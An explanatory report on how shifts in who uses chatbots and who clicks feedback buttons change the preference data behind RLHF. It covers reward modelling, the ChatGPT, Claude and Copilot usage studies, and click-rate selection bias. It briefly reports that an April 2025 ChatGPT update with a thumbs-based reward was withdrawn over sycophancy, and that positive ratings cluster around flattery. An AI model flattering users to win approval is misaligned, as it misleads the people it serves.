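# How changes in who gives feedback shift the preference data used to train AI models

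## How does feedback become a training signal, and what can make it drift?

Chat models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude learn part of their behaviour from people's judgements of their answers. Someone picks one of two replies to the same question, or clicks a thumbs-up under a single reply, and the company later uses large numbers of these records to adjust the model. The records are called preference data, and a rater is anyone whose judgement enters them, paid or not. The group of raters changes over time, since a product that starts with a few enthusiasts may later reach the general public, and at every stage only some users click. The average judgement can therefore shift even if nobody changes their mind.

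The arithmetic behind that statement is simple, but how much it matters in practice is harder to establish, because no published study appears to have measured both a change in a deployed chatbot's users and the resulting change in its training signal. The evidence is piecemeal, and some of it is much stronger than the rest.

### From judgements to a reward

The standard technique for turning feedback into a training signal is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow users' requests. Second, they collect preference data and use it to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Third, they have the language model write answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers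 more likely. RLHF is now only one part of the later stages of training, alongside imitating good example answers and practicing on problems with checkable solutions. Lambert says RLHF mainly influences style and preferences that are hard to quantify, and raters are likely to disagree on these.

Most preference data consist of comparisons. A rater sees two answers and marks the better one, sometimes also rating how much better it is. These data don't record whether either answer is correct. If both are wrong, the rater marks the one that seems less bad.

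To turn choices into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It makes the probability that answer A beats answer B depend only on the gap between their rewards:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, its chance is about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%.

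To build a reward model, developers take a language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, r, and adjust the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). It is about 0.13 if the model rates the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it rates it 2 points below.

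Only the gaps between rewards affect the predictions, since adding the same amount to every reward leaves them unchanged, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The formula also has no term for the rater. It assumes that all raters share one preference mechanism, and Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring real differences between raters can bias the rewards away from the intended population. If many raters judge a single pair of answers and a share p of them choose A, the best-fitting reward gap is log(p / (1 − p)), so the gap depends on who the raters are.

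Clicks on single answers need different treatment because there is no pair to compare. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a classifier at Meta to predict whether an answer from the company's chatbot would receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages get one, so they built a set of a million examples in which 10% had hearts. Every answer without a heart counted as a negative, so a delighted user who did not click and an annoyed user look the same in the data. The resulting score therefore reflects both users' approval and their habit of clicking.

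In the last step developers maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with:

E[r(answer)] − τ × KL(new model, starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's distribution of answers has moved from the old model's, and τ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Without the penalty, the chat model can drift into odd answers that score well because of errors in the reward model. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains the chat model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption.

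Companies usually combine several rewards. Han and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, then tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for the Love score. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar mixture for ChatGPT. In an April 2025 update, the company added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, but it withdrew the update within days. Other AI models now make some of the judgements. Outsiders do not know the balance between human and AI preference data in the newest systems, though Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

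The delay between a judgement and its effect on the model can range from hours to weeks. In Lambert's example of a purchase from a data vendor, batches arrive weekly over about six weeks. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, described a system that turns users' interactions into rewards and produces a new version of its model as often as every five hours. A change in who uses the tool could therefore affect training within hours.

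### Three kinds of rater

Paid workers supply most of the preference data behind the best-known models, according to Lambert. They usually work through a vendor and receive long written instructions, but it is still unclear whether they apply those instructions or their own values. Some projects ask workers to use their own values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents a dataset for which 3,603 paid workers in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India judged answers by their own opinion instead of a rubric. Although all of them were paid, they contributed unevenly, with the median worker completing 26 conversations and the busiest 249.

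Invited and opt-in testers are fewer and closer to the company. In-house experts at OpenAI spend time with each new model before launch, and in 2025 the company announced plans for an "alpha" phase open to users who want to give direct feedback. Anthropic has a Trusted Tester Program whose members agree to let the company train on their chats. Testers' opinions may decide whether a model is released even if those opinions are never used as a reward in training, so this group's influence is hard to measure from any dataset.

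Ordinary users judge answers as they use a product, by clicking a thumb or emoji or choosing between two replies it occasionally shows them. They are untrained, and most were never asked for feedback. Han and colleagues argue for using this source because expert annotators with guidelines may not share users' priorities. But a click depends on more than the quality of the answer. In *CharacterFlywheel*, an account of Meta's role-playing chatbots, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that users often skip the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and give it at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. The researchers kept paid annotators' comparisons as the main reward and used predicted thumbs-ups only to help choose example answers for training.

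A change in users can alter the preference data even when the users rate nothing themselves. In the same project, paid annotators judged answers in conversations that ordinary users had started, so the users determined what the annotators judged.

### What the average is made of

Sort the raters into groups in any way that puts each judgement in exactly one group: by the month in which they joined, say, or by country. Then the following holds exactly, whatever the groups are:

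average approval = sum over groups of (group's share of the feedback) × (approval in that group)

"Approval" can mean the share of clicks that are thumbs-up, or the share of comparisons in which raters chose answer A over answer B. It covers only recorded judgements, and group members who gave no feedback may think differently.

A group's share of the feedback is not its share of the users. The number of judgements that a group contributes is a product of three things:

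judgements from a group = number of people × interactions per person × feedback rate

A group's feedback rate is the proportion of its members' interactions on which they leave a judgement. Dividing by the total across all groups gives the group's share.

A hypothetical chatbot shows how much the two kinds of share can differ. Its 10,000 early enthusiasts each receive 100 answers a month, rate 2% of them, and approve of 60% of those they rate. Its 10,000 newcomers each receive 20 answers a month, rate 1%, and approve of 80%. The number of newcomers later grows to 200,000, and then a more visible button doubles the percentage of answers they rate.

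| Situation | Newcomers' share of users | Newcomers' share of feedback | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 9% | 61.8% |
| After the growth in newcomers | 95% | 67% | 73.3% |
| After the new button | 95% | 80% | 76.0% |

Approval stays at 60% in one group and 80% in the other. If each approval had been a choice of answer A over answer B, the growth in newcomers would have roughly doubled the fitted reward gap between the two answers, from 0.48 to 1.01.

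### What can move the average

Drift is a change over time in the recorded judgements of comparable answers. The example shows two possible causes. New people change the sizes of the groups. Feedback rates or the number of interactions per person can also change, which alters who responds even if the user base stays the same. Both causes change each group's share of the feedback, and the part of a change in the average that comes from these shifting shares is called the composition effect.

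Approval can also shift within a group when people change their minds. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) criticises the common practice of recording a person's preferences in a single session and treating them as fixed. Lambert asks whether repetitive labelling itself shifts a rater's preferences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, lists fatigue as one influence on judgement and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to catch annotators whose labels change over time.

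Changes in what people ask for are a less obvious cause of drift. Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of positive to negative reactions differed widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. If one use grows relative to another, average approval changes even when the same people apply the same standards. OpenAI said in 2025 that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. New kinds of request often come from new users, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

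The answers being judged also change with every release, because developers prefer to collect judgements on their latest model. Better answers should earn more approval, which would raise average approval. This is not drift in the strict sense, since the answers are no longer comparable.

Nie and colleagues' results suggest how quickly preference data can become outdated when several of these things change together. A reward model trained on their data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of comparisons from that month's batch, in which annotators judged finished conversations. Agreement fell to between 56% and 58% on the three later batches, from October to December. For live conversations, it fell from 61% to about 50%, which is chance level. The annotation guidelines stayed largely constant, but the product, the chat model and the conversations all changed, so the drop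 can't be attributed to any single cause, including the raters.

Redesigning the interface can also change what people approve of and who gives feedback. On Meta's chatbot, a Love reaction takes a long press, which some users will never discover. Comparison screens differ in whether they offer a tie. Lambert notes that users may think a reasoning model is less intelligent when it replies too fast, and that there has been little research on the effects of small interface changes.

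### Records without raters

A company knows when it released a new model or button, but its preference data may not record the arrival of new people or a change in who responds. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model requires only a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one, so the training software accepts a file with no other columns.

Privacy gives companies a good reason to keep feedback separate from the identity of the person who gave it. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* states that the company separates thumbs feedback from the user's ID before using it and does not combine it with the user's other conversations. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that the company reduces the personal information in its training datasets. OpenAI's policy also affects whose conversations are in the data. The company does not train on business customers' content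 by default, but if an individual who has opted out of training gives thumbs feedback, the whole conversation may be used for training. These practices don't rule out keeping a coarse label, such as the month an account was opened, but a company would have to choose to keep it.

Researchers outside the companies usually have even less information. In *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Chalkidis examined the public documentation of six model families and found little about how developers select annotators or how annotators' backgrounds might influence the data. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), citing that work, says major developers virtually stopped reporting such details after 2022. The companies may hold more information than they publish. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) treats PRISM, which links each rater's judgements to a demographic survey,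 as a rare exception among public datasets.

Without group labels, only the total on the left of the identity is visible. In the invented example, average approval rose from 61.8% to 73.3% because newcomers arrived. If nobody had arrived but both groups had begun approving 11.5 percentage points more of the answers, the average would also have risen to 73.3%.

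## How have the users of AI chatbots changed since launch?

Preference data rarely include who gave each judgement, but AI companies publish a fair amount about who uses their products. The longest record is for ChatGPT. Usage studies measure people and messages but don't count how many thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings each group gives, so a change in users shows only that the preference data may have changed.

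### ChatGPT from launch to mid-2025

The main source is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, September 2025), a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation. It covers ChatGPT's consumer product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, by which time about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. Most of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, and they used internal records that outsiders cannot reanalyse.

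OpenAI does not ask users for their gender, so the researchers inferred it from first names, excluding names that are not typically masculine or feminine. In the first weeks after launch, about 80% of the users they could classify had masculine names. By June 2025, the figure was 48%, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI's summary, *How people are using ChatGPT*, reports that feminine names made up 37% in January 2024 and 52% in July 2025. Their share therefore rose fairly steadily, by about 17 percentage points in the first fourteen months and another 15 in the next eighteen.

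That is a large change in users, but it could have little effect on the average judgement. With two groups, the composition effect equals the change in one group's share times the gap in approval between the groups. Suppose women approved of some kind of answer 5 percentage points more often than men, and both groups used ChatGPT and gave feedback equally often. A rise in women's share from 20% to 52% would lift average approval by only 1.6 points. Gender alone would move the average much further only if men and women judged very differently or gave feedback at very different rates.

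The newcomers probably differed from the first users in other ways too. Duke Fuqua's *How Do 700 Million People Use ChatGPT?* quotes Chatterji, OpenAI's chief economist, describing early adopters as "mostly men in tech". Researchers can't infer from a first name whether someone works in tech, though that may matter more than gender for how the person judges an answer about code.

The geographic mix of users also changed. By May 2025, adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. However, a fast-growing group can still make up a small share of users. For example, if a group with 2% of all users grew by 80% while everyone else grew by 20%, its share would rise to about 3%.

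Users aged 18 to 25 sent 46% of the messages in the study, which left out anyone under 18. Their share of users could be lower if they send more messages each than older people do.

It also left out people who were not logged in and people who had asked OpenAI not to train on their data, as Axios noted in *The ChatGPT gender gap is closing*. Leaving out the second group matters less here than it would in a study of the general public, since most of those people's conversations stay out of training too. The restriction to consumer plans also matters less here, even though business use looks very different. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, estimates that 82% to 89% of Copilot Chat use is for work, against 27% for consumer ChatGPT. But business content stays out of training by default, so a consumer sample is closer to the people whose feedback could reach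 the model than it first appears.

### The Signals releases of 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI turned this one-off study into a regular series called Signals. OpenAI (2026) still excludes minors and people who had opted out of training. According to the method notes for the first version, OpenAI samples 100,000 consumer messages a month, starting in July 2024. Language models sort the messages, and OpenAI adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy. OpenAI counts a first name as masculine or feminine only if it belongs to one gender more than 95% of the time.

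The downloadable figures on names and age are shares of messages, so a rise in the share from users with feminine names could mean that more women joined or that the women already there wrote more. Some of OpenAI's accompanying articles count users instead, so their figures may not be comparable with the downloadable ones on the same subject.

OpenAI's releases show that ChatGPT's user base continued to broaden in the first half of 2026. *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that in the first quarter, more than half of the users whose gender OpenAI could infer had feminine names. People over 35 also sent a larger share of messages than before, though those under 35 still sent the most. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that by the end of June, more than half of active users wrote mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese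 or Arabic. It also reports that since July 2023, the number of weekly users had grown fastest, in relative terms, in Africa and Asia.

The gender balance of users differs widely between countries. Feminine names are much more common than masculine ones in Brazil, Colombia and Poland, while masculine names dominate in Pakistan, Bangladesh and Mali. The worldwide share of users with feminine names could therefore rise if the number of users grew faster in Brazil than in Pakistan, even if the share within each country stayed the same.

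A study from outside OpenAI gives weak support to the company's name-based estimates of users' gender. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT* (a different work from the one by Chatterji and colleagues), paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to share their complete ChatGPT histories and state their age and gender. Women made up 55% of the Brazilian participants and 24% of the Pakistani ones, which fits OpenAI's estimates. The support is weak because the researchers recruited through Clickworker, a site for paid online tasks, so the gender mix also reflects who does that kind of work in each country.

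The shift in age has continued since then. In August, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) put the number of users above 1 billion and reported that the share of messages from people over 35 had risen in nearly every country over the past year. The share rose by more than 10 percentage points in France and Czechia. The age figures cover only users who stated their age. The latest update, OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), was released on October 26 and extends the series to September. It still omits business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

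According to the June release, users were sending 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. New users therefore tend to make up a smaller share of messages than of users at first, but their share of messages grows if they stay. A surge of sign-ups could keep changing the mix of interactions, and with it the preference data, for months after the surge ended.

### What people ask ChatGPT for

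Requests changed along with the users. Chatterji and colleagues found that messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70% of the total between mid-2024 and mid-2025. "Work" here means employment, so a message about a student's essay counts as non-work. The table includes an estimate of how much the number of each kind of message grew. For the two topics, the estimate is based on the change in each topic's share and the roughly 5.8-fold growth in all messages.

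| Kind of message | Share in mid-2024 | Share in mid-2025 | Growth in number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not related to work | 53% | 73% | 8 times |
| Related to work | 47% | 27% | 3.4 times |
| Writing (any purpose) | 34% | 24% | about 4 times |
| Technical help (any purpose) | nearly 12% | about 5% | about 2.5 times |

Technical help's share of ChatGPT messages fell by more than half, even though the number of such messages more than doubled. The share fell because other requests grew much faster, not because people who wanted help with code left in large numbers.

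Some evidence suggests that the changes in the table are not simply a result of the new users. Work-related use rises with age, so an influx of older people should, other things being equal, have raised the work share. Multimedia use, which includes making and analysing images, reached 7.8% of messages in the second quarter of 2026, and OpenAI links its growth to an image generator released that April. Some technical work has probably moved to coding agents such as Codex, which these figures exclude, so measured technical use can fall even if the same programmers are still using AI for that work.

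Roy Chowdhury and Garimella sorted donated chat histories into the three categories used by Chatterji and colleagues: asking for information, asking for a task to be done, and "expressing", where the user wants neither. Expressive conversations rose from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more in all four countries over three years, a further change that worldwide averages may understate. The share also rose within individual users' histories, so newcomers cannot account for all of the increase. OpenAI had put expressing at 11% of ChatGPT use in 2025, but it counted messages, while Roy Chowdhury and Garimella counted conversations.

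### Claude and Copilot

Anthropic's regular study of Claude, the Economic Index, tracks tasks and countries more closely than people. The March edition (Anthropic, 2026) compared samples of conversations from November 2025 and February 2026. Personal use rose from 35% to 42%, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Anthropic attributes the change partly to new, more casual users who signed up around February and partly to students' winter holidays. If work accounts for all the remaining conversations, its share stayed at about 46%, whereas on ChatGPT the share of work fell steeply.

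Newer Claude users seem to want different things. The newest users devoted 44% of their conversations to personal matters, compared with 38% for people who had joined a year earlier. Anthropic cautions that this comparison leaves out people who joined a year ago and then stopped using Claude. Those who left may have been the more casual users.

Claude's use across countries also differs from ChatGPT's. It became slightly more concentrated, with the 20 countries with the highest use per person accounting for 48% of population-adjusted use in February, up from 45%.

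In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) linked about 9,700 survey responses to the respondents' use of Claude, and only 12% of these respondents were women. Anthropic warns that the survey does not represent the general population, and the company also excluded infrequent users, so 12% may be too low even for Claude's own users. The survey began in April 2026, so there is no earlier figure to show a trend. Still, the difference from ChatGPT is large enough to suggest that findings about one chatbot's users should not be applied to another's.

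The same edition shows why short samples can mislead. Personal use of Claude rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, a bigger difference than the rise between November and February. Much of that weekend difference must come from the same people wanting different things from Claude.

The public evidence on Microsoft's Copilot comes from what people discuss with it. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 37.5 million Copilot conversations from January to September 2025. By September, programming had lost ground and culture and history had gained, which the researchers took as a sign that use had spread beyond early technical adopters, GeekWire reported. That reading is plausible, but it relies on a change in topics to infer a change in users, and the ChatGPT data show that topics can change for many other reasons.

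*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed individual users of Bing Copilot, Microsoft's search chatbot, so it could separate changes in people's habits from changes in who was using it. The study covered April to September 2024 and included only people who had not used Copilot in the first three months of that year. Over the study period, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of tasks, and requests to write text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. The 11,905 users who were tracked individually barely changed their habits. Where their behaviour did change in the same direction as the overall trend, the overall change was about three times as large. Most of the trend came from people who joined later and used Copilot differently from the start.

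Surprisingly, Bing Copilot's later users brought more demanding tasks than its earlier ones, so newcomers are not always more casual users, as the ChatGPT and Claude figures might suggest. It is also surprising that the source of the change differed from ChatGPT's, where more than two-thirds of the growth in non-work use happened within cohorts. The two findings cover different periods and products and use different measures, so they don't contradict each other, but neither can serve as a general rule.

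Hicke and Tomlinson also compared Bing Copilot with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that many researchers use to study users and to train models. Its creators collected the conversations by offering free access to OpenAI's models through Hugging Face, a site popular with AI developers. Even among WildChat's least active users, programming made up 14.5% of conversations and creative writing 21.6%, against 5.1% and 3.5% for the equivalent group on Bing Copilot. Anyone who treats WildChat's users as typical will therefore mistake an unusually expert group for the public. The ChatGPT study also used WildChat messages to check its automatic classifiers against human judgement, so the classifiers' accuracy on messages from later, less technical users is less certain.

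## Which users leave feedback, and how much do the most active ones count?

A user's judgement enters the preference data only if the user notices a way to give feedback and takes the trouble to give it, and the company is allowed to use it. Each condition excludes some people, and they may judge differently from those who remain. Statisticians call the resulting error selection bias. Collecting more feedback in the same way does not reduce it, because the same kinds of people are still missing.

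### Whose feedback companies may use

Unless the user opts out, OpenAI may train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts, except temporary chats. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can decide whether OpenAI may train on the teenager's conversations. The raters can therefore include teenagers, although OpenAI's usage statistics exclude everyone under 18. If consumers allow it, Anthropic trains on their Claude chats, except incognito chats.

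Thumbs feedback has looser rules. When a Claude user clicks a thumb, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. On ChatGPT, as the first section described, a click can make a conversation available for training even if the user has opted out. Users who opt out therefore appear in the data only through the conversations they rate. If they tend to click only when an answer annoys them, the data will miss their good experiences.

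Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI trains on business customers' content by default, but their exceptions differ. If an employee clicks thumbs up or down in Claude for Work, Anthropic may train on that conversation. OpenAI requires the organisation to opt in, either for one project or for everything. People who use AI at work may therefore be better represented in Claude's thumbs data than in ChatGPT's. The size of the difference depends on how many organisations opt in and how many employees click, numbers that neither company's policy includes.

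### Who finds the button

Some users never notice that they can give feedback. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examined 32 AI products, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus, and found that feedback tools were often hard to find and unclearly worded. The problem is probably worse across AI products as a whole, since the study included only those that already asked for feedback. Twenty-four experts at eBay, which collaborated on the study, also rated some of the products against 11 usability criteria, but their ratings don't measure how many users miss the feedback tools.

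A rough figure comes from Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, who surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Of the respondents who had never given feedback through the interface, 78 explained why:

| Reason for not giving feedback | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Did not know about the option | 27 |
| Not enough time or interest | 21 |
| Satisfied, and felt no need | 17 |
| Did not know how | 7 |
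| Other | 5 |
| Dissatisfied, but expected no improvement from feedback | 1 |

More than 40% of these people did not know that they could give feedback or did not know how. A more visible button could get them to give it. The data is also missing approval from the 17 satisfied users who gave no feedback, but only one person clearly had a complaint that went unrecorded.

### Who clicks

The same survey is useful early evidence on who gives feedback, but it has serious limits. Of the respondents, 63% were men and more than three quarters were aged 18 to 34. Before ChatGPT, 41% had used AI, machine learning or data science tools beyond casual exploration, and about a fifth worked or had worked in the field. Thumbs were the most common kind of feedback; 76% of respondents had clicked one at least once, while 29% had written a comment.

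Cooper and Zafiroglu warn that their sample does not statistically represent any group, including ChatGPT users and those who give feedback. They advertised on their own social media accounts and on forums used by many programmers, such as GitHub's and Kaggle's. They recruited others through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, after screening them with a survey about chatbot use and feedback. The 76% is therefore not an estimate of the share of all users who click. Recruiting on the forums may also partly explain the high share of men.

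Comparisons within the sample are more informative. Daily users were more likely than others to have clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, but the association was weak (Cramér's V = 0.166, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one). It was only narrowly significant (adjusted p = 0.045) after Cooper and Zafiroglu corrected for the risk of chance findings across their 40 tests. They found no significant association between clicking and gender (V = 0.080), age (0.059) or earlier use of AI tools (0.037). Most of the sample were men, but it provides no good evidence that men were more likely to click than women.

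Earlier experience did seem to matter for written comments, which take more effort. People who had used AI tools before were somewhat more likely to write one (V = 0.154). If that holds more widely, a company that reads comments to decide what to fix hears from a more experienced group than the users who leave thumbs ratings.

The survey supports the idea that heavy users are overrepresented among raters, but even its result for daily users is much weaker evidence that they rate a larger percentage of answers. The survey asked whether people had ever clicked, and daily users have had more chances. If everyone rated a random 1% of answers, someone who had received 10 answers would have about a 10% chance of having clicked at least once, while someone who had received 200 would have about an 87% chance.

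In 2023, ChatGPT users who asked for a second answer could mark it as better than, worse than or the same as the first. Survey respondents who did this were much more likely to have also clicked thumbs up or thumbs down (V = 0.319), the strongest association in the survey. Adding another way to give feedback may therefore produce more judgements from existing raters and few from new ones.

### How rarely people click

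People probably overstate how often they click the feedback buttons. Among the survey respondents who had clicked a thumb, 53% said they did so at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, counted real feedback clicks on a coding assistant that Google's developers use internally. The 372 developers they sampled, who had each made more than 10 requests over nine weeks, rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns (0.6%), and about 2% of conversations contained a rating. The people and the products differ, but the gap is so large that the survey respondents, some of whom were screened on feedback, can't be typical.

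Other published rates use different units. Han and colleagues reported that about 0.1% of messages on Meta's chatbot receive a Love reaction. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 1% to 3% of users give thumbs feedback. That is a percentage of users, so the percentage of answers rated could be much lower.

People express opinions more often in their messages than through thumbs ratings. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of developers' follow-up messages and found a positive or negative reaction in about 8% of turns, around 13 times the share that had a thumbs rating. About seven in eight of these reactions were negative. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found a similar pattern in two public collections of chatbot conversations, where users often complained in later messages and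 rarely praised an answer.

Thumbs ratings on Claude are much more positive. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how Claude's users rely on it, drew on 563,612 interactions that users rated between October 2024 and November 2025, and 79.8% of the ratings were positive. The products differ, but typed feedback is also likely to be more negative than clicks because a typed complaint, unlike a thumbs-down, may get the user a better answer straight away. A company that switched from one source to the other could see a large change in apparent satisfaction with no change in its users.

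The positive share of Claude's ratings also changed over time, falling from 75.7% in October 2024 to 72.8% in December, then rising to 83.7% by the following October. Better models are an obvious explanation for the rise, but *Who's in Charge?* also raises the possibility that the ratings came from different people, or from the same people in different situations. As models make fewer basic mistakes, users have fewer failures to report, and other kinds of conversation make up more of the feedback. Over this period, software development's share of rated conversations shrank, while the share about personal and emotional topics grew.

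The researchers could not separate these explanations, even with access to the rated conversations. They sampled almost the same number of ratings each month, so they could not measure whether clicking became more or less common. Signs of vulnerability, such as distress or isolation, became more frequent in the conversations, but the researchers could not tell whether more vulnerable people had begun to give feedback or whether users had become more willing to disclose their problems.

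### When dissatisfied users click more often

A low feedback rate would do little harm if the rated answers were a random sample of all answers. It becomes a problem when how likely users are to rate an answer depends on their opinion of it. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random".

Suppose that 80% of a chatbot's answers satisfy the user. Satisfied users click 1% of the time and dissatisfied users 4%. Out of 1,000 answers, 800 satisfy and earn 8 thumbs-up, while the other 200 earn 8 thumbs-down. The thumbs data show 50% approval. In general,

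recorded approval = s × a / (s × a + (1 − s) × b)

where s is the share of answers that satisfy, a is the feedback rate of satisfied users and b is that of dissatisfied users. Only the ratio of a to b matters. If both rates doubled, the company would have twice as many clicks and the same 50%.

A change in that ratio produces drift on its own. In every row below, 80% of answers satisfy.

| Satisfied users click | Dissatisfied users click | Thumbs-up per 1,000 answers | Thumbs-down per 1,000 answers | Recorded approval |
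|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| 1% | 2% | 8 | 4 | 67% |
| 1% | 1% | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| 2% | 1% | 16 | 2 | 89% |

A new button or newcomers with different habits could change the ratio. Early enthusiasts may click to report faults they want fixed. If later users click mainly to say thank you, recorded approval will rise when they arrive, even if they are no more satisfied than the enthusiasts. No published study seems to have measured these two rates for a deployed chatbot, so both the size and the direction of the error are unknown.

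For Claude, the formula gives a very wide range of possible satisfaction rates. If satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to click, the 79.8% positive rate would match actual satisfaction. The satisfaction rate would be about 94% if dissatisfied users were four times as likely to click, but only about 50% if satisfied users were four times as likely. The clicks alone cannot narrow this range, so estimating what silent users think requires other information.

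Some dissatisfied users stop using the product and so stop rating it. Nam and colleagues found that developers who did not return to the Google assistant in the second half of the study had tended to write more negative messages earlier than those who did return. The correlation was only 0.15, and people abandon tools for many reasons, but departures of this kind would make the remaining ratings look better over time.

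### Who accepts an invitation

Companies can also ask for feedback instead of waiting for it. Cooper and Zafiroglu describe a competition OpenAI ran at ChatGPT's launch for reports of risks and harms. Winners received $500 in API credits, which programmers use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. These credits are worth most to programmers, so the prize probably attracted more of them.

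Comparisons that appear during normal use should be less selective, because users don't have to look for a feedback button. Google's *Feedback* describes one such system in AI Studio, the company's tool for building with its models. Users occasionally see two answers side by side, and Google records which one they prefer. Answering is voluntary, so some selection remains, and users of a developer tool are already an unusual group.

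Chatbot Arena, also called LMArena, is a public website where anyone can compare the answers of two anonymous models. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such open platforms may attract too many researchers, AI enthusiasts and people from industrialised countries. This concern is plausible but has not been measured. Even less information is available about companies' own testers. There seems to be no public profile of Anthropic's Trusted Testers, for example, or of the people who joined the opt-in testing that OpenAI announced after withdrawing its April 2025 update.

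### How much heavy users count

Users rate individual answers, so people who use a product more have more chances to leave feedback. Suppose that out of 100 users, 10 send 20 messages a day and the other 90 send 2. The heavy users send 200 messages a day and the rest send 180, so the heavy users account for 53% of messages. If they are also twice as likely to rate each answer, they account for 69% of ratings. Each heavy user then has as much influence on the average rating as 20 ordinary users.

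How far this distorts the average depends on how differently the two groups judge:

distortion = (heavy users' share of ratings − their share of users) × (their approval − other users' approval)

If heavy users approve of 60% of answers and everyone else approves of 80%, the average across people is 78%, but the average across ratings is about 66%. If both groups approved of 80%, the heavy users could supply almost all the ratings without changing the average.

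Heavy users lose influence slowly as a product grows. If another 100 ordinary users are added to the example, heavy users fall from 10% to 5% of all users but still supply 51% of the ratings. A product can therefore have a mass-market number of users while its ratings still come mostly from enthusiasts.

A/B tests can also overrepresent heavy users. In these tests, a company gives some users a new version of its software and others the old one, then compares the results. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a website with 100 heavy users, who visit every day, and 100 other users, who each have a 50% chance of visiting on any given day. A one-day test includes about 150 people, and two thirds of them are heavy users, compared with half of the whole population.

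A longer test includes more of the light users. Someone who visits with probability p each day has a 1 − (1 − p)^k chance of appearing at least once in k days. In the example, about 75% of the light users appear within two days and over 99% within a week. Real products also have people who visit very rarely and take much longer to appear. Under Wang and colleagues' model, the bias from missing them is roughly proportional to 1/k, so doubling the length of a test only halves it. In a simulated 14-day test where the true effect was 0.333, the ordinary estimate was too high by 0.022 on average, or about 7%.

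The researchers corrected most of this error by leaving out one day of data at a time, measuring how much the estimate changed, and extrapolating to a test of unlimited length. The method worked less well when novelty made users react more strongly to the new version at first. It also assumes a fixed population of users, which a rapidly growing chatbot does not have. Their evidence is a mathematical model and simulations, though they report that the correction also brought the results of short tests closer to those of long ones on real data.

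Waiting longer does not stop heavy users from being overrepresented in preference data. An A/B test of this kind averages over people, so each light user who eventually appears counts as much as a heavy one, but a collection of ratings usually counts each rating, so people who leave more ratings count more. On Wang and colleagues' website, heavy users make 100 of the 150 visits on an average day. If everyone left one rating per visit, heavy users would supply two thirds of the ratings whether collection lasted a day or a year.

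### How concentrated ratings are in practice

Published figures on the busiest raters are scarce and come from paid workers. For their 2026 dataset, Chang and colleagues paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to question chatbots and judge the answers. Of the 83 workers who took part, 27 completed 80% of the tasks, averaging about 40 each, while the others averaged about 5. The researchers later removed 24 workers for poor-quality data, who had done only 9.4% of the tasks.

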